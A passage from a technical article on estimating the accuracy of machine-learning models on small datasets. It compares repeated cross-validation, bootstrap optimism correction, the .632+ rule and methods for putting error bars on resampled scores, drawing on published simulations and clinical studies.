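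Larger differences were much easier to detect. On PatchCamelyon, WideResNet101 was 2.5 to 6.7 points less accurate than the other two convolutional networks with 80 or more training images. In pairwise comparisons with those networks, a single split ranked it lower in 62% to 78% of runs, and 20 splits ranked it lower in 96% to 100%.

### Variation between trained models

The sample gain measures only evaluation noise. Eve and colleagues compare each score with the true performance of the model it came from, so differences in quality between trained models cancel out. A gain of 11 therefore does not mean that the average score estimates the procedure's average performance 11 times as precisely. If the team's 200 examples happen to be poor training data, all its models will perform worse, because they all train on parts of the same 200.

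The ranking experiments give a rough idea of how much this matters. With 400 training images from PatchCamelyon, the gap between two networks' true accuracies, each averaged over 20 models, typically varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points from one study set to another. This omitted variation was smaller than the evaluation noise left in each network's score after 20 splits, which was about 1.2 to 1.5 points. On Yelp with 1,000 training reviews, the gap varied by 3.2 points and the remaining evaluation noise was about 1 point, so most of the uncertainty came from variation that the gain doesn't measure.

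### The objection to repeating cross-validation

Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, argue that repeating cross-validation estimates the wrong quantity. Each run of ten-fold cross-validation partitions the same dataset at random, so the average over many runs converges on the mean over all possible partitions. That mean need not equal the true accuracy of the model trained on the full dataset, or any other quantity a researcher cares about.

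They tested this on nine large public datasets. From each they drew a sample of 200 examples, ran ten-fold cross-validation on it 1, 10 and 30 times, and used the rest of the dataset to measure the true accuracy of the model trained on all 200. They did this for a decision tree and naive Bayes, giving 18 cases, and built a standard 95% confidence interval each time.

| Runs of ten-fold | Intervals containing the true accuracy | Average distance from the true accuracy (points) |
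|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 18 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5 of 18 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 2 of 18 | 2.9 |

The intervals became narrower with each repetition because their formula treats 30 tests of the same example as tests of 30 different examples, and most of them ended up missing the true accuracy. Repetition doesn't remove bias either. After 30 runs, 13 of the 16 intervals that missed were too low, as one would expect when the cross-validated models train on 180 examples and the final model on 200. With samples of 1,000, the intervals missed in 3, 12 and 13 of the 18 cases.

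The objection to the intervals is therefore sound, but the claim that repetition is not useful goes too far. The average distance from the true accuracy, calculated from the published figures, fell by almost a fifth over the first ten runs. It then stopped falling because the remaining error came from the sample and the bias.

O'Connell and Speiser quantify this limit exactly. The variance of repeated k-fold is the *sampling variance*, which comes from the draw of the dataset, plus the *split noise* of one run divided by the number of runs. The sampling variance is the variance of the mean over all partitions, so Vanwinckelen and Blockeel are right that repetition converges on that mean. But as an estimate of the procedure's average performance at that training size, the repeated score never has a higher variance than a single run, and it has a lower one whenever there is any split noise.

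The two sets of experiments also have different baselines. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel measure what repetition adds to a full ten-fold run, which has already tested every example once, whereas Eve and colleagues measure what it adds to a single split, which has tested a fifth of the examples. A single run of five-fold cross-validation provides much of the gain that Eve and colleagues measure.

### One run with many folds, or several runs with few

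Eve and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with five-fold cross-validation instead of random splits, using 240 training images from PatchCamelyon. One five-fold run gave gains of 6.3, 3.9 and 5.0 for three networks, while five random splits gave 3.5, 3.2 and 4.4. After 20 fits, the two methods gave similar gains, within wide margins of error. This fits the theory that k-fold has the smallest variance at a given training size and that random splitting catches up as the number of splits grows.

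In theory, one run with many folds is also better than several runs with few, so 20 fits are better used for one 20-fold run than for four rounds of five-fold cross-validation. But this result depends on joint effects between training examples being small, and the theory leaves out random variation between fits, such as a neural network's starting weights. Ridge regression meets these conditions well, and it gained nothing beyond the ceiling of 5. Gains were largest for procedures whose errors changed most from fit to fit.

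A simplified calculation for the team assumes that two models' losses on the same example have correlation r and that results on different examples are independent. The variance after R rounds of five-fold cross-validation is then σ²/5 × (r + (1 − r)/R). The table gives the standard error from evaluation noise alone, in points.

| Fits | Random splits, r = 1 | Five-fold, r = 1 | Random splits, r = 0.5 | Five-fold, r = 0.5 |
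|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

If the models always fail on the same examples (r = 1), repeating five-fold cross-validation adds nothing. If r is 0.5, four rounds reduce the standard error from 2.8 points to 2.2. A single 20-fold run would leave it at 2.8, since only one model would still be tested on each example, although its estimate would be less biased. Eve and colleagues did not run 20-fold cross-validation, so they did not test this comparison directly.

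The team can check whether more repeats would help by running five-fold cross-validation twice and comparing the two sets of 200 answers. If nearly the same examples are wrong both times, a third run is hardly worth the computing time.

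## Which procedure comes closest to the true performance?

Researchers usually compare estimators as in the experiments on repeated splits, by drawing many small datasets from a very large one, applying every estimator to each, and checking the results against the same model's score on the remaining data.

The simplest estimate of a model's performance is its score on its own training data, which medical statisticians call apparent performance. It leaves every example available for training and needs no extra fit, but on small datasets it is usually far too high. When Collins and colleagues fitted their 14-predictor regression to samples of 200 trauma patients, the AUC on the same patients ranged from about 0.7 to just under 1, against 0.815 for the model built on the whole dataset. The overestimate shrank as the samples grew and was negligible in very large ones. As noted earlier, it does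 not shrink this way for models that can memorise their training data.

### Correcting the training score with the bootstrap

Bootstrap estimators start from the training score and estimate how much too high it is. They redraw the dataset and retrain the model each time, whereas the bootstrap interval described earlier only redraws test results. Clinical statisticians mostly use a version associated with Frank Harrell. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021) sets it out step by step. The team would apply it as follows, using scores invented for this example.

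1. Train on all 200 examples and score the model on the same 200. Suppose it gets 90%.
2. Draw 200 examples at random from the dataset, with replacement. This resample contains about 127 different examples, some of them more than once, and misses about 73.
3. Repeat the whole learning procedure on the resample. Score the new model on the resample (say 92%) and on the original 200 examples (say 83%).
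4. Do this a few hundred times and average the differences. The average, 9 points here, is the estimated optimism.
5. Subtract it from the training score, which leaves 81%.

Step 3 is the weak point because the original 200 examples include the 127 that the new model trained on. A model that memorises its training data gets all 127 right and can make mistakes only on the other 73. If the labels are coin tosses, it gets about half of those 73 right and scores about 82% on the original data. The estimated optimism is then 18 points when it should be 50, so the corrected accuracy is 82%, although the model does no better than guessing on new examples.

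The *.632 estimator*, which Bradley Efron proposed in 1983, uses the missed examples separately. Let E_out be the average error on examples that a resample missed, and E_train the original model's error on its training data. E_out is pessimistic, because each model has learned from only about 63% of the examples, so Efron averaged it with the optimistic training error:

E.632 = 0.368 E_train + 0.632 E_out

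For a memorising model, E_train is zero and this formula simply shrinks E_out by more than a third. On coin-toss labels it gives an error of 31.6% when the truth is 50%. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, therefore made the weight depend on the amount of overfitting. Their *.632+ rule* first needs the no-information rate γ, the error that the model would make if inputs and labels were unrelated. With two classes, γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p is the share of positive labels and q the share of positive predictions. The rule is then

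R = (E_out − E_train)/(γ − E_train)

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R)

E.632+ = (1 − w) E_train + w E_out

R runs from 0, when there is no overfitting, to 1, when the model does no better on examples left out of its training sample than it would with no information. As R rises from 0 to 1, w rises from 0.632 to 1 and the weight on the training error falls to 0.

The rule can still be optimistic. Suppose a memorising classifier has zero training error and a 24% error on left-out examples, and the classes are balanced, so γ is 50%. Then R is 0.48, w is 0.77, and the estimated error is 18.4%. If the learning curve has already flattened, the true error is also 24%, so the estimate is almost 6 points too low.

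Efron and Tibshirani tested this kind of learner in simulations with 20 training examples and two features. Their classifier gives each new example the label of its nearest training example, so it always scores 100% on its training set. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. The typical error is the root mean squared difference, in percentage points, between the estimated accuracy and the fitted model's true accuracy over 200 simulated datasets.

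| Estimator | Informative features: average | Typical error | Useless features: average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 58.2% | | 50.0% | |
| Training score | 100% | 42.0 | 100% | 50.0 |
| Optimism correction | 85.0% | 27.1 | 82.0% | 32.2 |
| .632 | 73.2% | 16.2 | 68.0% | 19.0 |
| .632+ | 62.0% | 9.9 | 56.1% | 9.2 |
| Missed examples only | 57.6% | 9.5 | 49.3% | 9.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 58.1% | 12.3 | 48.7% | 13.6 |
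| Five-fold, one run | 57.7% | 13.4 | 49.2% | 13.9 |
| Five-fold, ten runs | 58.0% | 11.0 | 49.1% | 11.7 |

Here the .632+ rule was 4 to 6 points too optimistic on average but still had a smaller typical error than cross-validation, because it varied less from dataset to dataset. Across all 24 of their experiments, with 14 to 100 training examples, its typical error was a median of 78% of leave-one-out's. Some of that advantage came from capping the estimated error at the no-information rate, which helps most when the features are useless. Leave-one-out was also a weak baseline. In the table, ten runs of five-fold cross-validation, which take the same 50 fits as the bootstrap, come much closer to the .632+ rule.

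### Regression on small clinical datasets

Clinical statisticians have mostly tested these methods on logistic regression, which with only a few predictors cannot memorise many patients. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, split two large medical datasets into small ones. One gave 50 datasets of about 82 pregnancies, each with 15 or 16 cases of Down syndrome and three predictors. The other gave 150 datasets of about 128 births, each with 25 or 26 emergency caesareans and five predictors. They measured the C statistic, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, and treated each model's AUC on all the other small datasets pooled as its true AUC.

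The training score averaged 0.915 for Down syndrome against a true 0.886, and 0.741 for caesareans against a true 0.681. A single split with a third of the data held out was too low on average for caesareans. Leave-one-out was too low in both because, as described earlier, it pools scores from different models. The other methods showed no significant bias. The table gives the median amount by which each method's absolute error was smaller than the single split's, and the standard deviation when Smith and colleagues reran a method 50 times on one dataset.

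| Method | Gain over a single split: Down syndrome | Caesarean | Scatter on rerunning: Down syndrome | Caesarean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-fold, one run | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| Ten-fold, 20 runs | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Optimism correction, 200 resamples | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Leave-pair-out | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |

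One run of ten-fold cross-validation on the same Down syndrome data gave an AUC anywhere from 0.805 to 0.964, depending only on the shuffle. With 15 or 16 cases spread over ten folds, a typical fold had only one or two, so each fold's AUC was almost meaningless. Twenty runs removed most of this scatter. In an accuracy example from *Model validation in machine learning*, 20 runs of stratified five-fold cross-validation still ranged from 85.8% to 90.8%. An estimate that varies little between reruns can still be inaccurate.

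In further simulations, Smith and colleagues varied the number of events (cases) per predictor. With ten or more events per predictor, repeated ten-fold cross-validation, leave-pair-out cross-validation and the optimism correction performed about equally well. With five or fewer, the optimism correction tended to overestimate the AUC, especially when the true AUC was 0.71 or less, while cross-validation tended to underestimate it by a smaller amount. Yet with two events per predictor, the optimism correction had a smaller mean squared error than cross-validation because its estimates varied less.

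Iba and colleagues compared the three bootstrap estimators in 80 simulated scenarios based on a heart-attack trial, using seven ways of building a logistic regression and 500,000 fresh test cases. In datasets of 48 to 170 patients, with three to five events per predictor and half the patients having the event, the training AUC was 0.07 to 0.16 too high. The optimism correction and the .632 estimator mostly cut this excess to 0.02 to 0.04. The .632+ estimator stayed between 0.01 too low and 0.02 too high, but it varied more. For penalised regressions with eight predictors, its typical error was 0.07 to 0.10, against 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two. From about ten events per predictor upwards, all three did well.

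Adding more resamples does not remove the remaining optimism. Park and Lee (2026) prove this in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* for unpenalised logistic regression with normally distributed predictors whose number grows in proportion to the number of patients. With balanced classes and nearly useless predictors, the training AUC exceeds 0.5 by about √(κ/π) when κ, the number of predictors divided by the number of patients, is small. The correction removes only about 71% of that excess.

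The shortfall arises because each resample repeats some patients and leaves out others. A refitted model's excess over 0.5 is about 1.41 times the original model's when measured on its own resample, where repeated patients count more than once. On the original data, which include its training patients, the excess is about 0.71 times the original model's. The correction subtracts the difference, about 0.71 times the original excess, when it should subtract all of it. With ten useless predictors and the team's 200 examples, the training AUC would average about 0.63 and the corrected AUC about 0.54, although the model predicts no better than chance.

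Park and Lee also calculated the limits for 38 combinations with real signal, with up to one predictor for every five patients. The corrected AUC was too high in all of them, by as much as 0.10. K-fold cross-validation is also biased in this setting, but its estimates are too low, because the models it tests have K/(K − 1) times as many predictors per training patient as a model fitted to all the patients (1.11 times for ten folds).

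### Flexible models and thousands of features

Random forests and models with thousands of features are a harder test. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) trained random forests with more than a hundred predictors on 9,610,318 mental health visits to predict suicide within 90 days. Only 2,318 of these visits preceded a suicide. They used 3,754,137 later visits to the same health systems as the reference for true performance.

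| Forest trained on | Estimator | Estimated AUC | AUC on later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the patients | Test on the other half | 0.846 | 0.814 |
| All visits | Five-fold cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| All visits | Optimism correction, 500 resamples | 0.878 | 0.811 |

All three estimates were too high, but the optimism correction was too high by 0.067, about three times as much as cross-validation. Based on the optimism correction, a health system that flagged the 10% of visits with the highest predicted risk would expect the forest to catch 63% of suicides. The forest caught 53% on later visits, and cross-validation had estimated 50.5%.

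Some of the gap on later visits may reflect changes in patients and record-keeping rather than a fault in the estimators. Coley and colleagues also chose the forest's settings on the same folds they used for cross-validation, which made the cross-validated estimate slightly optimistic. Neither point explains why the optimism-corrected estimate was 0.046 higher than the cross-validated one on the same data. Coley and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlap between each resample and the original data. They warn that the .632 and .632+ estimators may fail for the same reason, but they did not test those two. The study covers one dataset and one learner, and it can't separate the effects of rare events, many predictors and the forest itself.

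A more recent comparison had far more features than patients. In *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model*, Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues (2025) simulated head and neck cancer patients with 15,000 gene-activity measurements, 200 of which affected the risk of recurrence or death. They fitted penalised Cox models, which are regressions for the time until an event, to 100 datasets of each size and tested the models on 1,000 separate simulated patients. The table gives the average three-year AUC for the lasso, a penalty that drops most predictors, with the standard deviation across datasets in brackets.

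| Estimator | 100 patients | 500 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test patients | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Plain bootstrap | 0.82 (0.04) | 0.77 (0.07) | 0.73 (0.06) |
| Single 70:30 split | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.54 (0.06) | 0.58 (0.04) |
| .632+ | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.02) | 0.56 (0.02) |
| Five-fold, ten runs | 0.52 (0.10) | 0.56 (0.04) | 0.61 (0.03) |
| Nested five-fold | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.63 (0.03) |

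The plain bootstrap is cruder than Harrell's version because it trains on a resample and scores on the whole original dataset without subtracting any optimism. With 100 patients, it gave an AUC of 0.82 for models that predicted no better than chance. Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues recommend k-fold cross-validation and nested cross-validation, which chooses the penalty in an inner loop, and they call the .632+ rule too pessimistic. But they measured its bias against an AUC of 0.82, which is what a model with the true coefficients would reach. Compared with the fitted models' performance on separate patients, the .632+ rule was almost exactly right with 100 patients, 0.02 too low with 500 and 0.04 too low with 1,000. Repeated five-fold cross-validation was within 0.02 on average at all three sizes, but with 100 patients its estimate from any one dataset was still noisy.

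### Can the training score match cross-validation?

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, argue that for a wide class of models k-fold cross-validation is no better than scoring on the training data. They compare how fast the bias of each method shrinks as the number of examples n grows.

A model's predictions differ from the best its learning procedure could reach with unlimited data for two reasons. Predictions vary from one training set to another, and this variability shrinks like n^(−a). There is also a systematic gap, which shrinks like n^(−b). Let c be the smaller of a and b. Iyengar and colleagues prove that the training score overstates performance by order n^(−2a), because reusing the training data hides only the variability. K-fold cross-validation understates performance by order n^(−2c), because training on fewer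 examples makes both the variability and the gap worse. Since c is never larger than a, the bias of k-fold never shrinks faster than that of the training score. Leave-one-out has a smaller bias than either, but its advantage is often negligible compared with chance error.

In their experiments, sometimes the training score was closer to the true performance and sometimes five-fold cross-validation was. For a nearest-neighbour regression trained on 2,400 examples, with the number of neighbours growing like n^(2/3), five-fold cross-validation underestimated performance by almost five times as much as the training score overestimated it. With 9,600 examples the ratio was 14. The order reversed in a portfolio problem where the number of neighbours grew only like n^(1/4). There, with 2,400 examples, the training score's bias was about 20 times that of five-fold cross-validation.

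The nearest-neighbour case shows why the theorem gives little assurance with only 200 examples. Suppose a regression averages the outcomes of the k nearest examples, and the noise in each outcome has variance σ². On the training data, every example is one of its own neighbours. If the neighbours are otherwise close enough to be interchangeable, the average squared error is σ²(1 − 1/k) on the training data and σ²(1 + 1/k) on new data, so the training error is too low by 2σ²/k. With normal noise, the chance error of an average squared error over 200 examples is about 0.1σ². With 14 neighbours, about the square root of 200, the gap between training and true error is 0.14σ², which is larger than the chance error. With one neighbour, the gap is 2σ², which is all of the true error.

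The proofs also need conditions that the team's problem does not meet. The number of examples must grow without limit while the number of features stays fixed. The loss must be smooth or nearly so, but a classifier's accuracy jumps whenever a prediction changes class. Removing one example must barely change the model. In the main experiments, each tree of the random forest trains on only n^0.4 examples, which is about 22 out of 2,400. In a standard forest, each tree trains on a resample as large as the dataset, so any given example is used to train about 63% of the trees. A neural network that fits its training labels perfectly has a training error of zero for any n, so its optimism does not shrink at the rates in the theorem unless its true error does too.

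Iyengar and colleagues state most of these limits themselves. They also warn that their result is about evaluating a model and may not apply to choosing one. If the team chose the number of neighbours by training accuracy, it would always choose a single neighbour. Where the stakes are high, they consider k-fold's pessimistic estimates a reason to prefer it.

### Estimating the error of one particular model

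A model's own test score tends to be the better estimate of its true error when the test set is large, and the average score of models from other splits tends to be better when it is small. Pan and colleagues combine the two in what they call an honest estimator.

They borrow a random-effects model from meta-analysis, where researchers use it to pool studies whose true effects differ. They assume that the true errors of models from different splits follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ². Each model's test score equals its true error plus chance error, and the chance errors of two scores are correlated if their test sets overlap. The spread among the scores, after subtracting what chance alone would produce, gives an estimate of τ². In the simpler version of the method, the estimate for the deployed model is

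(s/σ² + m/τ²)/(1/σ² + 1/τ²)

where s is the model's own score, σ its standard error, and m the average score over all the splits.

Suppose the deployed classifier scored 80% with a standard error of 6.3 points, the average over all splits was 79%, and true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points across models. The classifier's own score would get only 9% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 79.1%. With 1,000 test examples instead of 40, that weight would be 71%.

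Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the bicycle-rental forests. When they trained on 80 rows and tested on 220, the average distance from the true squared error was 2,050 for the model's own score and 2,040 for the cross-validated average. The simpler combined estimator reduced this distance to 1,940 and the fully Bayesian one to 1,925, about 5% to 6% less. At most other split sizes, the combined estimators performed about as well as the better of the two scores they combine. Their main benefit is that the analyst doesn't need to know in advance which score to trust.

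The gain is small, and the method needs 40 extra fits. It also assumes that the true errors are independent draws, although the training sets share most of their examples when the test sets are small. If the estimate of τ² is negative, which can happen with few splits, the simpler version uses the cross-validated average instead.

### How the choice depends on the amount of data

With a few hundred examples or fewer, repeated stratified k-fold cross-validation is the safest choice for most learners. In the comparisons above, its bias was small and usually pessimistic, while a single split was less accurate or less steady. Eve and colleagues also recommend splitting repeatedly on small data. For a regression with at least ten events per predictor, the optimism correction is as good and steadier from run to run. Under that rule, the team could include up to ten predictors if half of its 200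 examples were positive. For a random forest or any other model that can memorise its training data, the team should rely only on scores from examples the model never trained on. The .632+ rule is a reasonable alternative for very small datasets, where its low variance can outweigh a few points of optimism.

Resampling helps less as the dataset grows. With 20,000 examples and an accuracy of 80%, a 20% test set of 4,000 has a standard error of 0.6 points. Five-fold cross-validation would reduce it to about 0.3 but require four more training runs. The extra runs may be worthwhile for comparing two models half a point apart, but not for deciding whether an 80% accurate model is good enough to use.

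For rare outcomes, a dataset's effective size depends on its number of events. In the suicide study, training on half the patients did not measurably reduce performance, since both forests reached an AUC of about 0.81 on later visits. But the test half contained only about 1,160 of the 2,318 events, and the confidence interval for its AUC was 36% wider than the cross-validated one, close to the 41% expected from halving the events. Cross-validation therefore gave a more precise estimate even with 9.6 million visits.

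## How can an error bar be put on a resampled score?

The team's five-fold run gave scores of 80%, 85%, 72.5%, 82.5% and 80%, averaging 80%. The standard deviation of the five scores is 4.7 points. Dividing it by √5, as one would for five independent measurements, gives a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval from 75.9% to 84.1%. A common variant treats the 200 right-or-wrong answers as independent tests, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from 74.5% to 85.5%. Both calculations assume independence that cross-validation does not provide, so both intervals are usually too narrow.

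### Why the spread across folds is too small

As with random splits, the variance of the average of K fold scores depends on V, the variance of one fold's score over many fresh datasets, and C, the covariance between two fold scores from the same dataset:

V/K + C(K − 1)/K

C is usually positive, because a dataset that happens to be good to learn from raises all five scores together. A shift shared by every fold does not change the spread between them, so the squared standard deviation across folds averages V − C. Dividing it by K to estimate the variance of the mean score gives (V − C)/K on average, which is too small by C.

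Bates and colleagues describe the same problem for individual examples. Three numbers determine the variance of a cross-validated score over n examples: the variance a₁ of one example's loss, the covariance a₂ of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance a₃ of two losses in different folds. The variance of the score is

a₁/n + a₂(n/K − 1)/n + a₃(n − n/K)/n

The naive formula keeps only a₁/n and omits the covariances, which are small but add up over the many pairs of examples. The team's a₁ is 0.16. If a₂ and a₃ were each only 0.5% of that, they would double the variance of the score and raise its standard error from 2.8 points to 4.0.

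### No unbiased estimate from a single run

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula applied to the losses from one run gives the right variance on average for every possible data distribution. Estimating all three numbers from the data therefore cannot work in general.

The obstacle is the unknown true error, μ. The product of two losses from different folds has an expected value of a₃ + μ², so high losses throughout a run could come from a large a₃ or a large μ. The same problem affects a₁ and a₂, which leaves three measurable quantities, a₁ + μ², a₂ + μ² and a₃ + μ², and four unknowns. To cancel μ², an estimator would have to combine the three with weights that add up to zero, but the weights in the variance formula add up to one. Within one run, a procedure that had a lucky dataset therefore looks the same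 as one that is really better.

The theorem still allows estimators that are slightly biased, rely on assumptions about the procedure, or train more models on parts of the data. Each remedy below uses one of these approaches.

### How often the naive interval misses

Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that drops most features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The naive variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

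The naive interval failed less badly on easier problems. With ordinary linear regression on 20 features, its coverage was poor until the dataset reached about 400 examples. With ten examples per feature, or 200 in total, which is the size of the team's dataset, the interval missed about 1.5 times as often as it should. Bates and colleagues expect naive intervals to do better with more examples per feature and stronger penalties.

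Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured coverage on real data from a corpus of 2,047 public classification problems. For each dataset, he set aside half of the rows to approximate the true AUC, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, and built a nominal 95% interval for the AUC from the spread across folds. Over the 1,833 datasets on which logistic regression, a random forest and a decision tree all ran successfully, the intervals contained the AUC from the set-aside rows only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the correct multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from five values, raised coverage to 70%.

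Correlated folds cannot explain all of that shortfall. Even if the folds were independent and the true AUC were known exactly, an interval from five scores and a multiplier of 1.96 would contain it only about 88% of the time. The set-aside half is finite, so its AUC also has chance error. If that error is as large as the cross-validated AUC's, expected coverage falls to about 76%. The drop from 76% to 55% is therefore a fairer measure of the effect of correlation and other faults. Coverage was nearly the same for datasets under 200 rows (57%) and over 5,000 (56%), which Roth attributes to the structure of the variance estimate. Noise in the set-aside half would produce the same pattern, because as datasets grow, it shrinks at the same rate as the interval's width.

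### Correcting for the overlap between splits

Nadeau and Bengio's *corrected resampled t interval* is the cheapest remedy. It applies to repeated random splits and uses the assumption behind their variance formula, that two scores have a correlation equal to the test fraction t. C is then tV, and the squared spread s² across splits averages (1 − t)V. Dividing the true variance of the average by (1 − t)V gives the factor that turns s² into an estimate of that variance:

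SE² = s² × (1/K + n_test/n_train)

The naive formula includes only the 1/K term. Suppose the team makes 20 random 80/20 splits and the scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. The naive standard error is 6/√20, or 1.3 points, while the corrected one is 6 × √(0.05 + 0.25), or 3.3 points. With 19 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.09, so the margin grows from 2.8 points to 6.9. More splits cannot reduce the corrected standard error below 6 × √0.25, or 3 points.

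The correction is a heuristic, because the real correlation can differ from t. When the quality of the models depends strongly on which dataset happened to be drawn, the correlation is higher than t and the interval is too narrow. When each new model makes different errors, as in some of Eve and colleagues' experiments, the correlation is lower and the interval is too wide.

In Roth's comparison, the corrected interval reached only about 76% coverage, against 72% to 75% for the plain t interval. So small a gain is hard to reconcile with the formula, which makes a five-fold interval 1.5 times as wide. Roth's best interval, which used the standard deviation across folds without dividing it by √5, reached 87%. It would give the team a margin of 9 points.

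Nadeau and Bengio also proposed *conservative Z*, which measures the variance directly. The team would cut its 200 examples into two random halves, run repeated splitting within each half, and record the squared difference between the two average scores. The halves share no examples, so the two averages are independent, and half of the squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance of an average score from 100 examples. The team would repeat this with new random halves and average the estimates. Scores from 100 examples usually vary more than scores from 200, so the interval for the full dataset tends to be too wide. Roth calls his undivided-spread interval "Conservative-Z" as well, but it is a different method.

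### Nested cross-validation for error bars

Bates and colleagues designed nested cross-validation, a version of cross-validation that checks its own accuracy on held-out data. People also use the name for a separate method of tuning a model's settings. With five folds, Bates and colleagues' method computes the error bar as follows.

1. Set one fold of 40 examples aside.
2. Run four-fold cross-validation on the other 160, training each model on 120. The average is the inner score.
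3. Train one model on all 160 and score it on the 40 that were set aside. This is the outer score.
4. Record the squared difference between the inner and outer scores. Also record the chance variance of the outer score, which is the variance of its 40 losses divided by 40.
5. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside, then reshuffle and start again, many times over.
6. Subtract the average chance variance from the average squared difference.

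The subtraction works because of a simple identity. If c is the inner score, o the outer score and a the true accuracy of the model trained on the 160 examples, then

E(c − a)² = E(c − o)² − E(o − a)²

The team wants the left-hand side but cannot observe it because a is unknown, though it can estimate both terms on the right. The identity holds because the 40 set-aside examples are fresh, so the chance error in o is unrelated to the error in c.

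If the inner and outer scores typically differ by 8 points, the squared difference is 64. Subtracting 40, the chance variance of a score on 40 examples, leaves 24. This figure is for cross-validation on 160 examples, so Bates and colleagues multiply it by 4/5 to adjust for the full 200. The square root gives a standard error of 4.4 points. Because the subtraction can give implausible or even negative results, they also keep the standard error between the naive value (2.8 points here) and √5 times that (6.3 points, the standard error for 40 independent examples).

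The same computations can be used to correct for bias. The inner models trained on 120 examples and the outer ones on 160, so the gap between their average scores shows how quickly performance is still improving. If error falls in proportion to 1/n towards some floor, the improvement from 160 to 200 examples is 0.6 times the improvement from 120 to 160. With an inner average of 79% and an outer average of 79.5%, the corrected estimate would be 79.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 79.8%.

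The interval is meant to cover the true error of the model fitted to all the data. Bates and colleagues had proved that, in linear regression, cross-validation gives almost no information about how that model's error differs from the procedure's average error. An interval can still cover the model's error if it is wide enough to allow for the difference. Bates and colleagues targeted the model's error because the identity applies to it, and they knew of no similar identity for the average error.

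The table shows how often 90% intervals missed that true error, with ten folds and 200 reshuffles for the nested method. The last column gives the average width of the nested interval as a multiple of the naive one.

| Problem | Examples | Naive interval missed | Nested interval missed | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 features, easier task | 100 | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
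| Same, harder task | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Penalised logistic regression, 1,000 features | 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Same | 200 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Lasso, 500 features | 50 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Same | 100 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates in US communities, 99 features | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Same | 100 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
| Corn or oats from radar and optical data, 174 features | 100 | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

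The nested interval was better in every row, although it still missed too often in the smallest datasets. It also requires about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. Those fits took ten seconds on a personal computer for the simulation with 90 examples, but they would take more than a year of computing for a model that takes an hour to train.

Using a single 80/20 split and then refitting on all the data was also unreliable. The resulting intervals were about twice as wide as the naive ones in most of these problems, yet on the crime data they missed 25% of the time with 100 examples and 34% with 50. The test sets in those two cases had only 20 and 10 examples, too few for the normal approximation when errors are skewed.

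### An exact interval for a different target

Bayle and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved that the naive interval based on individual examples is correct in large samples if its target is redefined as the average true performance of the K models trained during cross-validation. The interval is the cross-validated score plus or minus 1.96 σ̂/√n, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the n losses, computed either over all examples together or within each fold and then averaged. For the team, the target is the average true accuracy of five classifiers, each trained on 160 examples. This target changes from one dataset to the next.

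This choice of target removes most of the covariance. If the dataset happens to make all five models unusually good, the score rises, but so does the quantity it estimates. Only the noise from the finite number of test cases remains, and the naive formula estimates that well. The proof also requires the training procedure to be stable, meaning that removing one training example barely changes the model's predictions.

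The interval is for the average accuracy of five models that will be discarded, which few people want to know. For a stable procedure with plenty of data, it also serves for the refitted model and the procedure's average, because all three are nearly equally accurate. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that for decision trees, the interval covered its own target well but covered the refitted model's true error much less often, because a tree's accuracy changes a lot with its training data. Coverage also fell as datasets grew for procedures that were still improving with more data, because the interval narrowed while its centre stayed at the performance of models trained on fewer examples.

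Austern and Zhou (2020) offer an interval for a more useful target, the average error of the procedure at the training size used in the folds. They estimate the variance by running cross-validation on half the data, swapping one example at a time for an example from the other half, and adding up the squared changes in the score. With 200 examples and five folds, this takes about 500 fits. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the published formula lacks a factor, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large as it should be. Bates and colleagues had found the intervals too wide by the same amount.

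### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

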